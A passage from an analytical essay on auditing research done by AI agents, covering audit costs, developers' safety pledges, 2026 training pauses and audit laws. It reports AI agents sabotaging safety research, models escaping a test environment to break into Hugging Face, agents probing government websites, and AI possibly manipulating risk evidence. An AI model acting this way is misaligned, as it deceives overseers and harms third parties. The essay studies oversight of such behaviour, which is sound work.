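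AI systems could speed up the necessary research. Greenblatt imagines one year with systems that triple the pace and another with systems that multiply it by ten, and estimates that together the systems would add about six years' worth of work after various losses. But five of those six years would come from the more powerful systems, so the company would first have to establish that those systems had not sabotaged the safety research. The Redwood study's results give little reason to think that short audits could establish this.

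His other reasons concern competition. Finishing the safety case would probably require a pause of many years, which he calls "lethal" to a company's position at the frontier unless every major developer had to pause too. He also thinks a relatively careful company might do more good by continuing, because it could use its powerful models to reduce risks from other companies. He expects the leaders of less careful companies to reach the same conclusion about themselves. Companies would therefore act alike, and the careful ones could spend only a small or moderate fraction of their resources on safety.

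That fraction could still be large enough to pay for audits. In the worked estimate, forty-hour audits of the decisive projects cost 11% of the research budget, far less than a company would lose by going several years without a new model. Greenblatt's argument is therefore much stronger against long pauses than against audits. It also applies to audits if their findings require a pause, since a company that expects to go ahead whatever the auditors find has less reason to pay for an audit.

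### Reasons to pay without being forced

A developer loses its own money when it acts on false research. Suppose one conclusion in ten is wrong, and auditors flag 55% of wrong conclusions and 35% of right ones, the rates the Redwood study measured for sabotaged and honest projects. Assume too that a ten-hour follow-up settles each flag. Each 90-minute audit then costs $225 plus an average of $555 for follow-up, and 5.5% of audits prevent the developer from acting on a wrong conclusion. The audits pay for themselves if acting on a wrong conclusion would cost more than about $14,000.

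Most $5,000 projects would not meet that test, but a result that decides the design of a million-dollar training run easily would. If the developer worries only about sabotage, and one project in 100 is sabotaged, the figure rises to about $137,000, which is still small compared with the cost of a frontier training run.

Developers can have good commercial reasons to audit capability research and still spend too little on auditing safety research. If an agent wrongly reports that a new training method improves a model, the developer will probably find out when the model performs worse than expected, and it bears most of the loss. But a developer whose agent wrongly reports that an attack does not work may sell an unsafe model profitably for years, while customers and third parties bear much of the risk.

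Serious incidents change this calculation, because the developer bears some of the harm through lost customers, investigations and interrupted work. Light checking also costs only 0.09% of a developer's research budget, too little to lose it a market. But the cheapest programme finds almost nothing, so a developer that adopts it sincerely gets much the same protection as one that adopts it for appearances.

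### The 20% compute pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI made one of the clearest promises of a safety budget by any developer. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team, co-led by Leike, that would try to solve within four years the problem of controlling AI much smarter than people. The company dedicated 20% of the compute it had secured to date to the effort.

OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024, in Fortune) reported that the team never received anything close to that amount, according to about half a dozen people familiar with its work. Researchers could request extra capacity between OpenAI's quarterly compute budget reviews, but the same people said the team's requests were routinely unsuccessful. Tech Brew, summarising a later New Yorker investigation, puts the team's share at around 1% to 2%, on the company's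 oldest hardware.

The sources in Kahn's article were anonymous, some of them because they feared for their jobs or their shares, and OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. But when Leike resigned, he wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled for compute. The sources disagreed about when the shortage started. One said the team had been short of compute from the start, while most said the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when Ilya Sutskever, the team's other leader, voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and lost his influence after Altman returned.

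The pledge was also hard to enforce because nobody had defined it. According to one of Kahn's sources, the team never learned whether it meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or very little until the final year. The pledge was smaller than it sounded, too, because it covered only the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, which would become a smaller share of the total as OpenAI added more. If the total had doubled every year, the pledged compute would have been 2.5% of it after three years.

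An audit budget could go wrong in the same way. A developer that promises to spend 5% of its research budget on audits can choose what counts as an audit, what counts as research and when to start. If the money depends on one senior person arguing for it every quarter, as the team's compute apparently did, it lasts only as long as that person's influence. The episode fits Shlegeris's case of limited political will much better than it fits the rushed reasonable developer, although OpenAI's leaders might have said they were reasonable and in a hurry.

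### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy tied levels of model capability to safeguards, which Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* as those needed to keep risk acceptable. The company pledged to pause if it could not provide them. In February 2026 it dropped this unconditional pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

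Anthropic (2026) reported that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed one of its policy's thresholds, which weakened the case it could make to other companies and to governments. It also said that governments had been slow to act and that one company might be unable to put some of the safeguards for more capable models in place by itself. But it said it had introduced the previous level of safeguards, which mainly protect against chemical and biological weapons, at a reasonable cost, so competition had not prevented it from paying for them.

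Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls the underlying difficulty a "collective action problem". It argues that if one developer pauses while the rest continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. This argument is convenient for a company that wants to keep going, but Greenblatt, who does not share Anthropic's commercial interest, made much the same argument a year earlier and predicted that companies would not pause alone.

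The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the two parts treat research audits very differently. Anthropic's own plan includes keeping central records of all critical AI development work and using AI to search them for security threats, worrying behaviour by people or models, and training that departs from the published principles for Claude. This is close to the middle programme, in which a model reviews every project, although the search is meant to find misconduct more than bad experiments.

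The recommendations for the industry go further. They apply once AI can replace a company's whole research staff at competitive cost, or has plausibly helped to double the rate of progress in AI capabilities. By then, the policy says, AI systems may have done much of the research behind a company's risk assessments, so developers should meet very high standards of evidence and consider whether AI systems have manipulated that evidence. This would require serious auditing of research. Anthropic says it cannot commit to these recommendations unconditionally on its own, but it has promised to follow them when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

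### What developers paid for in 2026

Both companies then paused some of their work. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into parts of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped its frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, and later decided case by case what could resume. Besides the two-week pause in reinforcement learning, it put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

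In August, after finding that its unreleased model Astra might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company used the two-week pause to improve isolation, network controls, monitoring and alignment training.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that its safeguards prevented behaviour that might call for such a pause. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed a pause in its own riskier training environments. It also moved about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Axios observed that both companies were slowing parts of their work but neither was stopping.

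OpenAI paused again in late September. The Associated Press reported that it had stopped training its latest models shortly after disclosing that its agents had probed US government websites, and that it would resume only when confident in additional safeguards.

Two other commitments made in September did not include a pause. OpenAI proposed safety cases as a condition for continuing frontier training runs. Anthropic agreed to embed outside evaluators in the company, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

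| Measure | Known cost | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | Two weeks of some training, and "great cost and delays" across the security work | Containment, monitoring and alignment training |
| OpenAI's expanded monitoring | About 20% of the inference compute that it monitors | Detecting unauthorised access, data theft and similar behaviour |
| Anthropic's pause | Several weeks in its riskier training environments | Security and review of those environments |
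| Anthropic's transfer of 150 engineers | About $3.6 million a month at $150 an hour | Security, reliability and privacy |
| OpenAI's proposed safety cases | No published figure | An argument that a training run is safe to continue |
| Embedded evaluators | No published figure | Outside scrutiny of a developer's work |

Assuming each works 160 hours a month, the 150 engineers supply an estimated 24,000 hours a month, 12 times what the worked estimate needs for 40-hour audits of every decisive project. Security engineers may not be qualified to judge an experiment on language models, so Anthropic could not simply have moved them to auditing. But reassigning so many engineers shows that a leading developer can redirect a large amount of skilled work when it thinks the need is urgent.

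OpenAI's monitoring is even stronger evidence that competition does not rule out a substantial tax. The 20% applies only to the cost of running the monitored models, so it is not directly comparable with the 11.45% for the middle audit programme, which is a share of the whole cost of research. But OpenAI still accepted a large continuing expense while competing for customers. The monitoring can also interrupt research, because OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity if the system raises an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

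The pauses followed incidents or signs of dangerous abilities, and most of the money and time went to containing models. That is understandable, because a break-in is visible, has a victim, and lets the company see what would have prevented it. None of this is true of a false research result until somebody acts on it and the consequences appear. A developer that responds mainly to incidents will therefore tend to spend too little on checking research, even if it is willing to spend a lot on safety.

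Safety cases would create more demand for research audits than any of the other measures. A safety case for a training run depends on experiments, many of which AI agents may have carried out. Anyone who assesses it seriously has to ask whether those experiments were sound. Embedded evaluators could help if they had access to complete research traces and time to follow them. They would also need permission to publish what they find, since METR's assessment of Anthropic showed how much a company may redact.

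### What changes when everyone pays

A shared rule can make a developer willing to pay for checks that it would not pay for alone. Suppose two laboratories split a $1 billion market equally, and thorough checking costs each of them $50 million. If only one skips it, that laboratory can release models sooner and takes $100 million in sales from its rival. Each laboratory that skips checking causes incidents that cost each of the two an average of $40 million, because customers and governments lose trust in the whole industry. The table shows what one laboratory earns, in millions of dollars.

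| | Rival checks | Rival skips checking |
|---|---|---|
| **Laboratory checks** | 450 | 310 |
| **Laboratory skips checking** | 560 | 420 |

A laboratory earns $110 million more by skipping the checks, whatever its rival does. Both therefore skip them and earn $420 million each, although each would earn $450 million if both checked. A rule that imposes an expected penalty of more than $110 million for skipping makes checking the better choice for both, and neither falls behind the other by paying for it. If inspectors detect only one violation in ten, the fine has to exceed $1.1 billion.

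The example also shows when a rule is unnecessary. If skipping a cheaper check saved $5 million and won $10 million in sales, but still led to $40 million in losses for the laboratory itself, the laboratory would check without a rule.

Promises like Anthropic's, to follow a standard if competitors do, can have a similar effect without fines, but they depend on each company seeing what the others are doing. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge of rivals' capabilities usually made the race they modeled more dangerous, but they also warned that secrecy makes it harder to build trust and reach agreements. Audit reports could avoid part of this conflict, because a developer can disclose how many projects it audited and how many planted flaws its auditors found without revealing how capable its next model is.

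A shared rule would affect some laboratories more than others. Those that have handed more of their research to agents would have more projects to check, and those with few experts would wait longer for the results. The rule also would not bind competitors outside its coverage, which is why Anthropic wants countries to harmonise their standards. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, takes a similar position for the company in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. He calls for mandatory national requirements for the few laboratories at the frontier, compatible international standards, and shared rules about when development should slow or stop. This is a considerable change from January 2025, when Greenblatt wrote that basically no company was publicly showing much interest in coordination. However, companies give up very little by supporting a rule before it takes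 effect.

### Audit laws and the White House accord

Several states have begun to set up outside audits. Annual independent audits begin in 2028 under Illinois's SB 315, which OpenAI supported. Lehane also endorsed two California bills on auditing that had passed the state legislature by early September. AB 1405 would create a register of AI auditors and require them to be independent, transparent and accountable. SB 813 would set up a process for recognising independent organisations qualified to assess AI risks.

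The three California bills, as Lehane describes them, deal with who may carry out an audit or assessment. He mentions no requirement to check a developer's research results. Rules about who may audit can still be useful, because a requirement to audit research would need competent and independent auditors. But if an annual audit covers only whether a developer followed its published safety policy, the developer can pass without anyone examining an experiment.

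On 29 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Those items don't include checking research results, although an external auditor could choose to look at them. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so a company that breaks it risks damage to its reputation but no legal penalty. In the example of the two laboratories, that damage would have to cost more than $110 million to change the outcome.

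An annual schedule also suits automated research poorly. A laboratory that finishes 1,000 projects a month will have produced 12,000 by the time the auditor returns, and it may have trained and released several models based on them. Outside auditors could use the visit to plant flaws and test whether the laboratory's own auditing catches them, but none of these measures, as described, requires anyone to check a result before the laboratory acts on it.
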